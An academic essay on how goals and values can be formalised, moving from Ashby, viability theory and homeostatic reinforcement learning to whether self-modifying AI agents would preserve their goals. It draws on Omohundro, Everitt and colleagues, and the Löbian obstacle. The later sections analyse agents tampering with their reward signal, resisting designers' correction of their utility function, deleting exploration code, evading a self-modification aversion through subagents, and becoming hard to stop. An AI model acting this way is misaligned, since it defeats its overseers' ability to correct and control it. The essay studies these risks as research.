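The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had developed a similar idea in *Design for a Brain* (1952). His "essential variables" are those that must stay within limits for the organism to survive. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, trace the concept back to physiologists' work on how the body keeps its internal conditions steady.

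Ashby also described a way for a system to find its own means of staying within limits, which he called ultrastability. It uses two feedback loops. In the first, the organism responds to its surroundings according to fixed settings. The second operates only when an essential variable goes out of bounds. It changes the settings, at random in the simplest case, until the variable stays within its limits again. Suppose somebody swaps the wires of a thermostat, so that it heats a warm room and leaves a cold one alone. An ordinary thermostat would do this for ever, but an ultrastable one would keep rewiring itself until it held the temperature in range. This simple kind of self-modification changes the wiring but not the limits that trigger the changes, and it needs no plan and no proof that a change is an improvement.

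Being within limits now does not guarantee that a system can stay there. Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, deals with this problem. Let $x$ be the state of the system, let $u$ be an action it can take, and let $\dot x = f(x,u)$ describe how the state changes. If $K$ is the set of acceptable states, the viability kernel is

$$\mathrm{Viab}(K) = \{x_0 \in K : \text{some course of action keeps } x(t) \in K \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}.$$

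For example, suppose an animal has enough energy for $e$ hours and is $d$ hours' walk from an unlimited supply of food. It is alive as long as $e > 0$, but it is in the viability kernel only if $e > d$. With three hours of energy and a four-hour walk, it is still within bounds but certain to die. With five hours of energy, it can survive if it sets off within the hour, and it is free to do other things until then. A definition of the animal's goal should refer to the kernel, because an animal that attended only to its present energy level might set off too late.

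### Reward as a return to a set point

Viability theory shows which courses of action are safe, but an animal still has to learn them. Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains this learning by deriving rewards from the animal's internal needs. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) traces the approach to the psychologist Clark Hull, who proposed in 1943 that animals choose actions that reduce their drives.

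Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the animal's internal state as a list of variables $H = (h_1,\ldots,h_N)$ with an ideal value, or set point, $h_i^*$ for each. The drive measures how far the state is from the set point, and the reward is the reduction in drive:

$$d(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r_t = d(H_t) - d(H_{t+1}).$$

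If $n = m = 2$, the drive is the ordinary distance. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of energy and 4 units short of water. Its drive is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. A meal that supplies 3 units of energy leaves only the water shortage, so the drive falls to 4 and the reward is 1. The same meal has a different reward in other internal states:

| Energy shortage | Water shortage | Drive before the meal | Drive after the meal | Reward |
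|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

Thirst makes food less rewarding, and eating beyond the set point is punished. Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, but ordinary distance does not capture this, because reducing a shortage from 6 to 3 earns the same reward as reducing it from 3 to 0. Keramati and Gutkin therefore choose $n > m > 1$. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the first reduction earns $36 - 9 = 27$ and the second only 9.

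They also prove that seeking these rewards amounts to keeping the body stable, provided that the animal discounts the future. In discrete time, one can see this by rearranging the sum of the rewards:

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t = d(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} d(H_t).$$

The starting drive $d(H_0)$ is fixed, so when $\gamma < 1$, the policy that maximises discounted reward also minimises discounted deviation from the set point. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel out of the total reward. An animal whose drive goes from 5 to 1 then earns a total of 4 even if the drive rises to 50 on the way, which might kill it. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason animals discount future rewards.

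The theory also covers learned anticipation. In an earlier experiment, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, shortly after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent rewarded for reducing its drive learned the same response.

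This resembles the way a smell becomes a goal, except that in the simulation the drive function and the set point never change, and the cue matters only because it predicts a change in temperature. Homeostatic reinforcement learning therefore formalises primary goals and treats higher-order goals as predictions about them. Gaveau and colleagues would also object that the theory combines all of an animal's needs into one number to optimise.

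A set point is also a fragile basis for the goals of a self-modifying system. An agent that could edit its set point could reduce its drive from 5 to 0 by making its present state the ideal one, but it would be just as short of the food its body needs. This is a reason to define the goal by what the system depends on rather than by its stored target.

### Functions and norms

Barandiaran (2004), in *Adaptive Behaviour, Autonomy and Value systems*, defines the function of a process as its contribution to the self-maintenance of the system it belongs to. On this definition, pumping blood is a function of the heart because it helps keep the whole animal alive, including the heart. A norm is a "closure criterion", a condition the system must meet for its processes to keep sustaining one another. Closure is "constructive" when the system builds its own components and "interactive" when it secures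 the matter and energy it needs from its surroundings.

Let $V$ be the set of states in which an agent is viable. Barandiaran calls the agent autonomous if, whenever its state is in $V$, it is still in $V$ a moment later. The agent needs behaviour when it cannot regulate an essential variable internally. An animal can cool itself by sweating, for example, but in extreme heat it has to find shade. In the simplest case, an essential variable such as energy follows the equation $\dot e = i(t) - k$, where $k$ is a steady loss and $i(t)$ is what the agent obtains from its environment.

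His definition of a value system requires three links. Events that affect the essential variables must change the value system's variables. Changes in the value system's variables must change the mechanism that controls behaviour. The resulting movements must help keep the essential variables viable. This definition specifies how values connect to the rest of the organism, which the 1994 report did not do when it described values as biases.

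Barandiaran tested the idea on a simulated agent that starts with 100 units of energy and loses one per unit of time. Its world contains two foods, A and B. One adds 5 units per unit of time, and the other is poisonous and removes 5. A small neural network controls the agent, and the connections to a neuron can change only when that neuron's activity leaves certain bounds, much as in Ashby's second loop. Simulated evolution selected the agents for high average energy, without rewarding any particular behaviour.

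In the first experiment, the same food stayed poisonous throughout each agent's life. After 3,000 generations, the agents learned from their first few encounters which food to prefer. Cutting the food-quality signal to one motor neuron destroyed this ability, so Barandiaran identified that neuron as a value system. Once learned, the preference became fixed. When he took the connections that had developed in a world where food A was good and tested them in one where it was poisonous, the agent kept returning to A and recoiling from it.

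In the second experiment, the two foods swapped roles during the agent's life, and evolution produced an agent that could cope with any number of swaps. But this agent behaved just as well when Barandiaran prevented its connections from changing. Good food triggered a back-and-forth movement that kept the agent nearby, while it passed straight through poisonous food and went on to the other one. The more adaptable agent was thus the one that did not modify itself. It always stayed wherever the food was good, though an observer who saw it switch from A to B might think its values had changed.

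The simulation does not really show an agent maintaining itself, because the programmer chose zero energy as the limit and nothing about the agent depended on staying above it. The plots of the agents' fitness extend far below zero, which is possible only if the agents kept moving after their energy had run out.

### A cell with limits of its own

Barandiaran and Egbert address this weakness with a model of a very simple cell, in which the limits of survival follow from the chemistry. A substance with concentration $A$ makes more of itself from food, which has concentration $F$, and also decays. With their constants,

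$$\dot A = \tfrac12 F A^2 - 0.075\,A^3 - A.$$

The first term is production, the second is the reverse reaction and the third is decay. If $F$ stays at 1.4, the cell survives when $A$ starts above 1.76, and $A$ then settles at 7.57. If $A$ starts below 1.76, production cannot keep up with decay and the cell dies. The researchers chose the reaction rates but did not separately set the limit of 1.76. If $F$ stays below about 1.1, the cell dies no matter how much $A$ it starts with.

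The cell's living states therefore fall into three regions. In the viable region, the cell will survive if the food level $F$ stays as it is. In the precarious region, it will die unless $F$ rises. In the terminal region, it will die whatever the food level, for example because its membrane cannot let food in fast enough. For each precarious state, the "normative field" is the smallest constant increase in $F$ that would return the cell to the viable region in time. Behaviour follows the norm if it tends to change $F$ in the same direction.

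Earlier models had a single boundary between life and death, so they could not represent a mistake from which the system recovers. Barandiaran and Egbert simulated cells that move like the bacterium *E. coli*, which mostly swims straight while food is increasing and turns at random when food is decreasing. One cell moved in the wrong direction twice and still survived. Another was by then following the norm by moving towards food, but died because it was not gaining food fast enough to meet the norm.

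Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that the norms in this model have no causal effect. The norms are facts about what would happen to the cell under different conditions. The cell senses $F$ and not $A$, so it would swim towards food in the same way even if more food were bad for it. It has norms without a value system, since nothing inside it evaluates how it is doing. Making its movement depend on $A$ would connect the norms to its behaviour, and experiments have found bacteria whose movement depends on their metabolism.

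### A thermostat, a parent, a convert and a program

A household thermostat meets the 2004 account's formula for autonomy if $V$ is a range of room temperatures. It does not meet the formula if $V$ must describe the conditions for the thermostat's own existence, because the thermostat stays intact when the room is cold. Barandiaran and Egbert call the norms of such devices "derived", and note that an object that is broken for one purpose can be perfectly good for another.

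It is less clear whether the thermostat has a goal of its own if it runs on a battery that fails in the cold. If it let the room get cold, it would lose the ability to warm the room again. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) calls this circular dependence "vulnerability". The thermostat comes close to interactive closure because it has to maintain a condition on which its own operation depends, but it does not build its own parts. Whether it has a goal of its own therefore depends on which kind of closure one requires.

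An animal that dies for its offspring is a harder case. A female octopus typically stops eating while she guards her eggs, and dies around the time they hatch. If her basic goal is to maintain herself, guarding the eggs looks like a malfunction. Barandiaran allows one agent to perform a function for another, as when a mother feeds her daughter, but this explains who benefits, not why the mother has the goal. Gaveau and colleagues could count guarding as an inherited bias, like avoiding predators, but it would then be a primary value that works against the basic goal. They set reproduction aside because their subject is autonomy, not life, so their theory does not cover the octopus.

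A rival account by the philosopher Ruth Millikan easily explains the octopus's behaviour, since it defines a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Barandiaran objects that an organism has no access to its evolutionary history, and that the account excludes new functions. One could also describe how the value works in the parent without explaining its origin. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* obtains helpful behaviour by linking the internal states of different agents. Similarly, one could add the offspring's drive, multiplied by some weight, to the parent's. With a large enough weight, a parent reduces its total drive by going hungry to protect its young. This describes the value in terms of the parent's internal state but does not derive it from self-maintenance.

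A person who changes religion needs the same food and warmth as before, so the change must be in their higher-order values. Associations may explain why someone likes the smell of incense, but it is hard to see how a chain of them would lead from bodily needs to a belief about God. *Transforming Agency* (2024) suggests another source of norms. It describes a person as a mesh of habits that asserts its own identity through action, and this identity generates norms beyond those of metabolism. For example, praying, keeping dietary rules and meeting other believers may each make the others easier to maintain. The norms of the religion would then be conditions for maintaining that mesh of habits.

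On this view, however, conversion looks like the death of one network and the growth of another, whereas the convert would probably describe it as one person changing their mind. Barandiaran and Egbert mention that a system could have several viable regions separated by precarious ones, and one might model conversion as a move from one viable region to another. The modeller would have to specify which variables are essential to a religious life and what their limits are.

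Software has no metabolism, and a program stored on a disk can remain intact for years without doing anything. If we remove the decay term $-A$ from the cell model's equation, every positive starting amount of $A$ leads to survival under any constant supply of food. At $F = 1.4$, $A$ settles at about 9.3. The precarious region and the normative field both disappear.

A designer could give a program something to maintain, such as the money that pays for its servers. The program would have to keep earning, because its balance would fall steadily and it would stop running when the balance reached zero. Like the thermostat with the vulnerable battery, it would have to secure its own supplies but would not build its own hardware. Gaveau and colleagues thought it might be possible to some extent to build additional basic goals into an artificial system. But if a program can rewrite almost all of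 its files, it is unclear what would count as its survival. Barandiaran and Egbert define being alive as maintaining an "ongoing organization as a unity", and leave the meaning of that phrase open. An animal's body gives a rough answer, but a program's files may have little in common with those it started with.

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that large language models have no standards of success of their own, because they imitate human text and depend on external signals to evaluate their outputs. The paper draws on the enactive approach, which explains cognition through the self-maintaining activity of living things. Dependence on external signals cannot be the decisive reason, since a worm also needs them to learn which smells lead to food. A better reason is that a language model does not start to deteriorate when its answers are wrong.

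### Does survival determine what a system values?

Even for a living thing, survival leaves most choices open. In the cell model, the normative field is zero throughout the viable region, so no norm applies to a cell that is already safe. Viability theory likewise permits any action that keeps the system inside the kernel. People with secure food and shelter make most of their important decisions under these conditions. Two people may survive equally well while one devotes their life to music and the other to making money.

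In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett finds a "problematic ambiguity" in how enactive theorists define value and normativity. The word "value" can mislead because it covers both a cell's need for food and a musician's devotion to music, and a definition that fits the first may not fit the second.

Adding a set point ranks states within the safe region, but the ranking depends on the exponent $n$ in the drive function. Suppose an animal can either have enough energy but be 5 units short of water, or be 4 units short of both. With $n = m = 2$, the drives are 5 and about 5.7, so it prefers the first option. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, they are 25 and about 22.6, so it prefers the second. If both shortages are harmless, survival gives no reason to choose one exponent over the other. A biologist could estimate $n$ from the animal's choices, but would again be inferring its values from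 its behaviour.

Gaveau and colleagues can reply that they never expected the basic goal to determine values by itself. It is a starting point from which other values develop through experience, so two animals with the same needs can come to value different things. This answers the objection well, but it makes the formal task larger. Deriving an animal's present values also requires a law for how associations form and fade, and a record of the animal's experience. The 1994 report does not provide such a law.

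The appeal to habits offers a different reply. If a person maintains a way of life as well as a body, fewer of their choices are neutral, because many of them support or weaken that way of life. A musician who stops practising is in no physical danger but may stop being a musician. But bad habits sustain themselves too. An addiction draws a person into routines, friendships and places that help to keep it going, so it would generate norms just as music does. Many addicts want to be rid of their addiction. A theory that derives values from whatever sustains itself needs a further principle to explain why that wish expresses their values better than the habit does.

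## Whether an agent able to rewrite its goals would keep them

A well-known argument holds that a software agent able to edit its own code would almost always leave its utility function alone, because it would judge any change by the function it already had. Its choice could resemble that of an addict able to delete a craving by editing their own brain. The addict would have to judge the edit by their current values, and the craving would be one of them.

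### The argument for goal preservation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He holds that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, or "drives", unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One of these is goal preservation. The transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) contains the main steps:

1. An agent takes the actions that it predicts will best achieve its goal.
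2. Changing its own goal is one of the actions available, and would affect everything it does afterwards.
3. After the change, the agent would pursue the new goal.
4. An agent that pursues a different goal is less likely to achieve the present one.
5. The agent will therefore predict that changing its goal is a bad way to achieve it, and will avoid the change.

Omohundro describes an arsonist trying to persuade a book-loving agent to burn books. If the arsonist succeeded, the agent would actively work against its current goal, so it has a reason to guard against such influence.

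Omohundro lists three exceptions to the fourth premise. First, a utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the time during which the function stored in the agent has the value zero. Second, storing the function might take so many resources that the agent gains by deleting parts it does not expect to use. Third, in an exception he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent may deter others from harming it by visibly adopting a desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would badly harm the agent itself.

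His argument also assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent. He expects self-improving agents to remove inconsistencies because they are wasteful. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever without improving its situation by its own standards. To stop, it has to change one of its preferences. Such an agent would therefore have to revise its goals before it began to preserve them.

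*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a difficulty for the parallel argument that agents will try to preserve themselves. Self-preservation may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve its goals as a set. The same applies to preserving goals. If an agent wants to collect stamps and to please its owner, who hates stamps, giving up the goal of collecting them might serve its goals best overall. Combining the two goals in a single utility function avoids this difficulty, but then the argument implies only that the agent will keep the combination, not each goal in it.

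### Three ways to judge a change of goal

Everitt and colleagues tested the argument in their model of self-modification, where each action $a$ also selects the next policy $\pi'$ or utility function $u'$. They found that the agent's decision depends on how it calculates the value of an action. They compare three value functions:

$$\text{Hedonistic:}\quad Q^{\pi}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u'(hae) + \gamma\,V^{\pi}(hae)\,\big]$$

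$$\text{Ignorant:}\quad Q^{\pi}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u(hae) + \gamma\,V^{\pi}(hae)\,\big]$$

$$\text{Realistic:}\quad Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u(hae) + \gamma\,V^{\pi'}(hae)\,\big]$$

In each case, $V^\pi(h)$ is the value of the action that $\pi$ chooses after $h$. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents score the whole future with their present utility function $u$. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy $\pi$ will keep choosing its actions however it modifies itself, so its formula is the same as in the basic agent model. The realistic agent takes into account that the new policy $\pi'$ will choose its later actions.

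Consider the chess-playing agent that can use a bug to make its utility function always return 1. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and suppose that an agent that tries to win earns an average reward of 0.6 per step, while one that does not care earns 0.1. Suppose also that the agent can send the command along with an ordinary move. Keeping the original function is worth $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$ to all three agents, but they disagree about replacing it:

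| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step, which adds up to 10 after discounting. The ignorant agent expects to play just as well after the change, so it is indifferent. The realistic agent compares the chess its future self would play with and without the change. If it made the change, it would still make one good move, worth 0.6, but its successor would have no reason to win and would earn only 0.1 per step. Those later steps are worth $0.9 \times 0.1/(1-0.9) = 0.9$ in total.

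Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. For a hedonistic agent, Theorem 14 states that always installing the constant function is optimal. This is because no plan can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the constant function reaches this limit after any history. The result also holds for a variant of the agent that correctly predicts its later actions, so better foresight would not solve the problem. At worst, the modified agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its utility, and might be hard to stop.

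According to Theorem 15, two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent have the same value to an ignorant agent. Such an agent predicts its future actions as if its present policy will choose them all, so the name of the next policy does not change the actions it predicts. The name does not affect the agent's beliefs or utilities either, because the theorem assumes that beliefs, utilities and policies do not depend on past modifications. The agent might therefore damage its own circuits without seeing any disadvantage. Designers risk building such an agent if they assume that its actions can affect only the outside world.

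Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. To prove this, suppose that the current policy is optimal and that a possible successor would act worse after some percept. The agent's beliefs give every percept some probability, so this successor has a strictly lower expected value than the original policy, and an optimal agent will not choose it. The successor it does choose must therefore act optimally at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to each later choice.

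A realistic agent can still modify itself, for example to run faster, as long as its actions remain equally good. Bill Hibbard had already proved in 2012 that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. His result does not rule out harmful changes, because an ignorant agent also has such a policy and yet is indifferent to modifying itself. Theorem 16 rules them out for the realistic agent because it covers every optimal policy.

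All three agents begin with the same utility function and beliefs, yet one replaces the function, one may or may not, and one keeps it. A utility function alone therefore does not determine what a self-modifying agent will pursue. A formal description of its goal must also include the rule it uses to evaluate changes to itself.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 16 assumes that utilities and beliefs are modification-independent, so a change to the agent matters only through the actions that result. Each of Omohundro's exceptions breaks this assumption. The self-referring utility function depends directly on what the agent stores. Freeing storage and deterring an enemy both change the agent's circumstances before its successor acts. The theorem and the exceptions are therefore compatible, but the theorem does not apply to an agent whose rivals can read its code.

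The guarantee also holds only for situations that the agent's own choices lead to. A chess agent that never gives its queen away could adopt a successor that plays absurdly after giving the queen away, because it does not expect this to matter. If a person took over for one move and gave the queen away, the successor would play badly from then on, and the theorem would still hold.

Another gap, which Everitt and colleagues point out, is that their result does not rule out tampering with the reward signal. The chess agent's original utility is the last reward it received. If it found a bug in the program that calculates rewards, it could make every reward equal to 1 and score 10 by its original function. It would then have stopped trying to win at chess without changing its goal at all. Omohundro recommends defining utility by what the designer wants to happen in the world, rather than by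 a register that counts the agent's wins.

Even with a well-protected reward, goal preservation has disadvantages. A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its original utility function. If the agent learns its values by a process that changes its utility function, it will have an incentive to switch that process off, unless the designers have made learning part of the goal. Designers also often make agents explore by trying random actions, so that they don't get stuck with a wrong model of the world. Such actions usually lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove the code that produces them.

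Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent self-modification by giving an agent an aversion to it. The agent might build a second agent to do the calculations it is averse to doing itself, or add a layer of software over its own code and change only that layer. But these workarounds would exploit a badly written rule. If the aversion also covered indirect changes, the agent would have no reason to evade it, because the aversion would be part of its goal.

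### Agents that make small mistakes

Real agents do not choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an "ε-optimiser", which makes choices whose expected value is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best available. They prove that if such an agent can modify itself, the policy it has at step $t$ may be worse than its original policy. The expected loss, measured from step $t$ onwards, is at most

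$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The first term follows from discounting. At step 1, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The agent can overlook a total loss of up to $\varepsilon$, so $\delta$ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. The second term is the most utility that any agent can get from step $t$ onwards, and so the most it can lose. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound grows about tenfold every 22 steps:

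| Step | Largest expected loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

By about step 67, the agent may have lost all the value it could lose. For example, it could adopt a successor that plays perfectly for 66 steps and then earns nothing. At the start, this loss counts for only $0.9^{66} \times 10 \approx 0.0096$, which is less than the 0.01 that the agent can overlook. If the agent discounted less, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the maximum loss would be 100, and the bound would reach it later, at about step 918.

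A loss can also come early if it is unlikely. In an example adapted from Tětek and colleagues, the agent's first percept is one it expected with a probability of only 0.001. A successor that earns nothing after this percept loses 9 units of utility, but the expected loss is 0.009. The formula therefore limits the expected loss, but the loss in a particular run can be much larger.

The discounting agent has little reason to care about these losses, but its designers may want it to work well for years and have introduced a discount factor only because planning that far ahead takes too much computation. Tětek and colleagues show that the worst case can come very close to the bound. They do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate like this, and they assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody corrects it.

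An ε-optimiser that cannot modify itself never loses more than 0.01 from any step onward. This is partly true by definition, because the comparison requires it to choose within 0.01 of the best after every history. The self-modifying agent has to meet this standard only at the first step, and its successors make the later choices. A fixed policy that met the standard only at the first step could also collapse at step 67. The danger comes from settling later decisions in advance without rechecking them, and self-modification is one way to do this.

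Errors of knowledge behave differently. An agent that optimises perfectly, but whose utility function is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ per step, loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.2 with the same numbers. If its utility function is right but its probabilities for the next percept are wrong by up to 0.01, it loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)} \approx 1.65.$$

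Neither limit changes between step 1 and step 1,000, and the limit for an agent that discounts the future too heavily is also fixed. The limits are fixed because Theorem 16 still applies to the agent's mistaken view of the world. The agent does not adopt a successor that is worse by its own calculation, including one that would correct the mistake in its utility function.

In this model, an agent can be wrong about what it will perceive, but it always knows which policy it is adopting. Everitt and colleagues make the same assumption and regard relaxing it as an important next step. A program that edits thousands of lines of its own code may well wrongly predict what the new version will do, and the fixed limits do not cover this kind of error.

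### Proving that a successor is safe

An agent could avoid such misjudgements by proving that a change is good before making it, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. The machine starts with a formal description of its own code, its utility function and what is known about its surroundings. It searches for proofs and rewrites its code only if it has proved that doing so now has a higher expected utility than keeping the present code, which would go on searching for something better. The same rule applies to every part of the machine, including the program that searches for proofs.

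Proof works well for limited changes, such as replacing a sorting routine with a faster one that always gives the same result. It is harder to prove anything about a successor that will act on new proofs of its own. The agent cannot check proofs that nobody has found yet, so it needs a general reason to trust them.

Let $T$ be the agent's proof system, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". If the successor also uses $T$, the agent would like to prove

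$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

for every statement $\varphi$ on which the successor might act. For instance, if $T$ proves that deleting a certain file is safe, then deleting it is safe. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why this is impossible in general. If $T$ includes ordinary arithmetic and proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then $T$ also proves $\varphi$ itself. A system that proved the implication for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including $0 = 1$, and be useless. A consistent system can vouch for its own future proof of $\varphi$ only if it can already prove $\varphi$.

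Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013. An agent can avoid it by giving its successor a weaker proof system whose soundness the agent can prove, but the successor then has to give its own successor a still weaker system. If the first agent's system consists of arithmetic and ten layers, each adding the axiom that everything below it is sound, the layers run out after ten generations.

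The obstacle does not make the successor unsafe. Mathematicians trust arithmetic although it cannot prove its own consistency, and an agent could likewise assume that its proof system is sound. But a Gödel machine acts only on what it can prove, so it might reject a good change.

Since the obstacle follows from a theorem, researchers have made progress by requiring less than proof. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them. They proved that it eventually comes to trust its own later judgement. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it already gives that statement a probability of about 90% or more. The result sets no practical bound on how long this trust takes to develop. It also concerns only beliefs, so the algorithm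 could trust a later self's mathematics without sharing that self's goals.

The self-editing coding agents of 2025 and 2026 use tests instead of proof, which avoids the obstacle but loses the guarantee, because a new version may pass the tests and fail elsewhere. Repeated testing can still prevent some of the deterioration that Tětek and colleagues describe if the programs, like the hyperagents, cannot lower the standard they have to meet. But a 50-step test would not detect a successor that fails at step 67.

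### Could a fully autonomous agent change its final goal?

The theorems describe agents that maximise a given utility function. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) doubts that a general intelligence would work this way. By "full autonomy" he means choosing one's own goal, which is close to how Gaveau, Rockland and Mitter used "autonomous" in 1994. He disputes what he calls the finality argument. In one version, an agent could justify changing its final goal only by appeal to a higher goal, and by definition a final goal has none above it.

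People sometimes change their final goals, or seem to. Someone may give up a political cause after many years and devote themselves to their family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution gave humans competing motives, so the person never had a single final goal. Totschnig grants that this may be true in some cases, and bases his own argument on the claim that an agent's goal depends on how it understands the world.

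What a goal means depends on how the agent understands the world. Suppose an AI has to maximise the number of paper clips. If it has used up all the paper and everyone who might have clipped it, it is unclear whether the objects it makes are still paper clips. Defining them by their alloy and shape would not permanently solve the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, which may turn out to be wrong. For example, we would not know today how to carry out an instruction from an earlier century that mentioned phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. Nobody can predict how an advanced AI would interpret its instructions after several scientific revolutions of its own.

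The best reply is that the agent could reinterpret its goal without changing it. A fixed utility function can give each history the score that the agent would consider right given everything it had learned by then. Theorem 16 applies to an agent with such a function, so the agent would protect its way of interpreting the goal. But the designers could not write this function out in advance, just as a biologist could not write one out for an animal whose criteria shift with context. Totschnig anticipates a similar reply and answers that the agent is still deciding for itself what its goal amounts to in practice. This seems right as a claim about what the designers can foresee. Totschnig's answer also creates a problem for Omohundro's advice about the chess register. A utility function defined on percepts contains no words to reinterpret, but it gives the agent a reason to manipulate its percepts,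 while a goal about the world needs concepts that the agent may later revise.

Totschnig also argues that a general intelligence would know a goal has authority only if some value supports it. If it found no value behind making paper clips, it would drop the goal and adopt one that it considered valid. He considers this argument "incontrovertible".

This assumes that the agent would act on its judgement. An agent that chooses whatever action leads to the most paper clips may believe, perhaps correctly, that nothing justifies making them. But this belief does not change how many paper clips each action produces, so it does not change the agent's choice. The belief matters only if the agent is already disposed to pursue what it judges valuable. In that case, doing what is valuable was already its final goal, and making paper clips was a means to it. Totschnig could accept this description and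 still deny that it helps designers, because they could predict very little about an agent's actions from a final goal as general as "do what is valuable".

In a published commentary, Dennis agrees that AI systems may change their utility functions, but gives more practical reasons. A perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality, so every agent has an imperfect one. An agent that never takes an action it *believes* will change its utility function may still take one that does. Many systems also do not choose the action with the highest expected utility. They may accept a good enough action to save time, or prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected payoff.

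The first of these points limits Omohundro's conclusion but does not contradict it. He predicts that an agent will try to keep its goals, and an agent that knows its model is imperfect has a reason to take precautions, such as keeping backups. The second point depends on how low the agent's standards are. If the realistic chess agent accepted any plan worth at least 5, it would still refuse to replace its utility function, because it values the replacement at 1.5. It might agree if it accepted any plan worth at least 1.

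Dennis also questions whether an agent must be able to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. An agent might make paper clips because they serve humanity, and switch to another product once there are enough. Its final goal never changes, but most people would probably call it autonomous. Totschnig could best reply that this agent could never reconsider its final goal. If its designers had defined "serving humanity" badly, the agent might fully understand their mistake and still keep the definition.

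This disagreement is partly about the word "autonomous", but it also has practical consequences. Dennis describes a system in which explicit rules, such as the laws of war, can veto the targeting decisions of an autonomous weapon. If designers could impose lasting values in a similar way, an agent could choose its own goals within limits they had set. Totschnig thinks that a general intelligence would find its own values and that the hope of controlling it is therefore unfounded.

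### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goal, even if that goal is perfectly clear. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro's argument is meant to cover agents with any ends, so it can appeal only to means-rationality.

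In an example from Southan and colleagues, as a critic retells it, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take Monday and Tuesday. She must press a "goal preserve" button on Monday or lose this goal overnight. She starts painting on Monday but does not press the button, so on Tuesday she no longer wants to paint the wall and does nothing about it. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time. They claim only that an agent that abandons its goal in this way is not instrumentally irrational. They do not predict that agents will abandon their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

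A standard position in philosophy gives this some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a "wide-scope" view, on which it is irrational to intend an end, believe that some means is necessary for it, and not intend that means, all at once. A person can avoid this by intending the means, dropping the end, or dropping the belief. Critics object that these responses do not all seem equally rational.

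The best reply to the timing problem comes from an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. Marian's mistake happens on Monday, when she decides not to press the button while she still has the goal and knows that pressing the button is necessary to achieve it. Means-rationality requires people to take the necessary means to their ends, so she is irrational on Monday, even though the wall doesn't go unpainted until Tuesday. Southan and colleagues respond that there is an exception when the means is keeping the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal when it fails.

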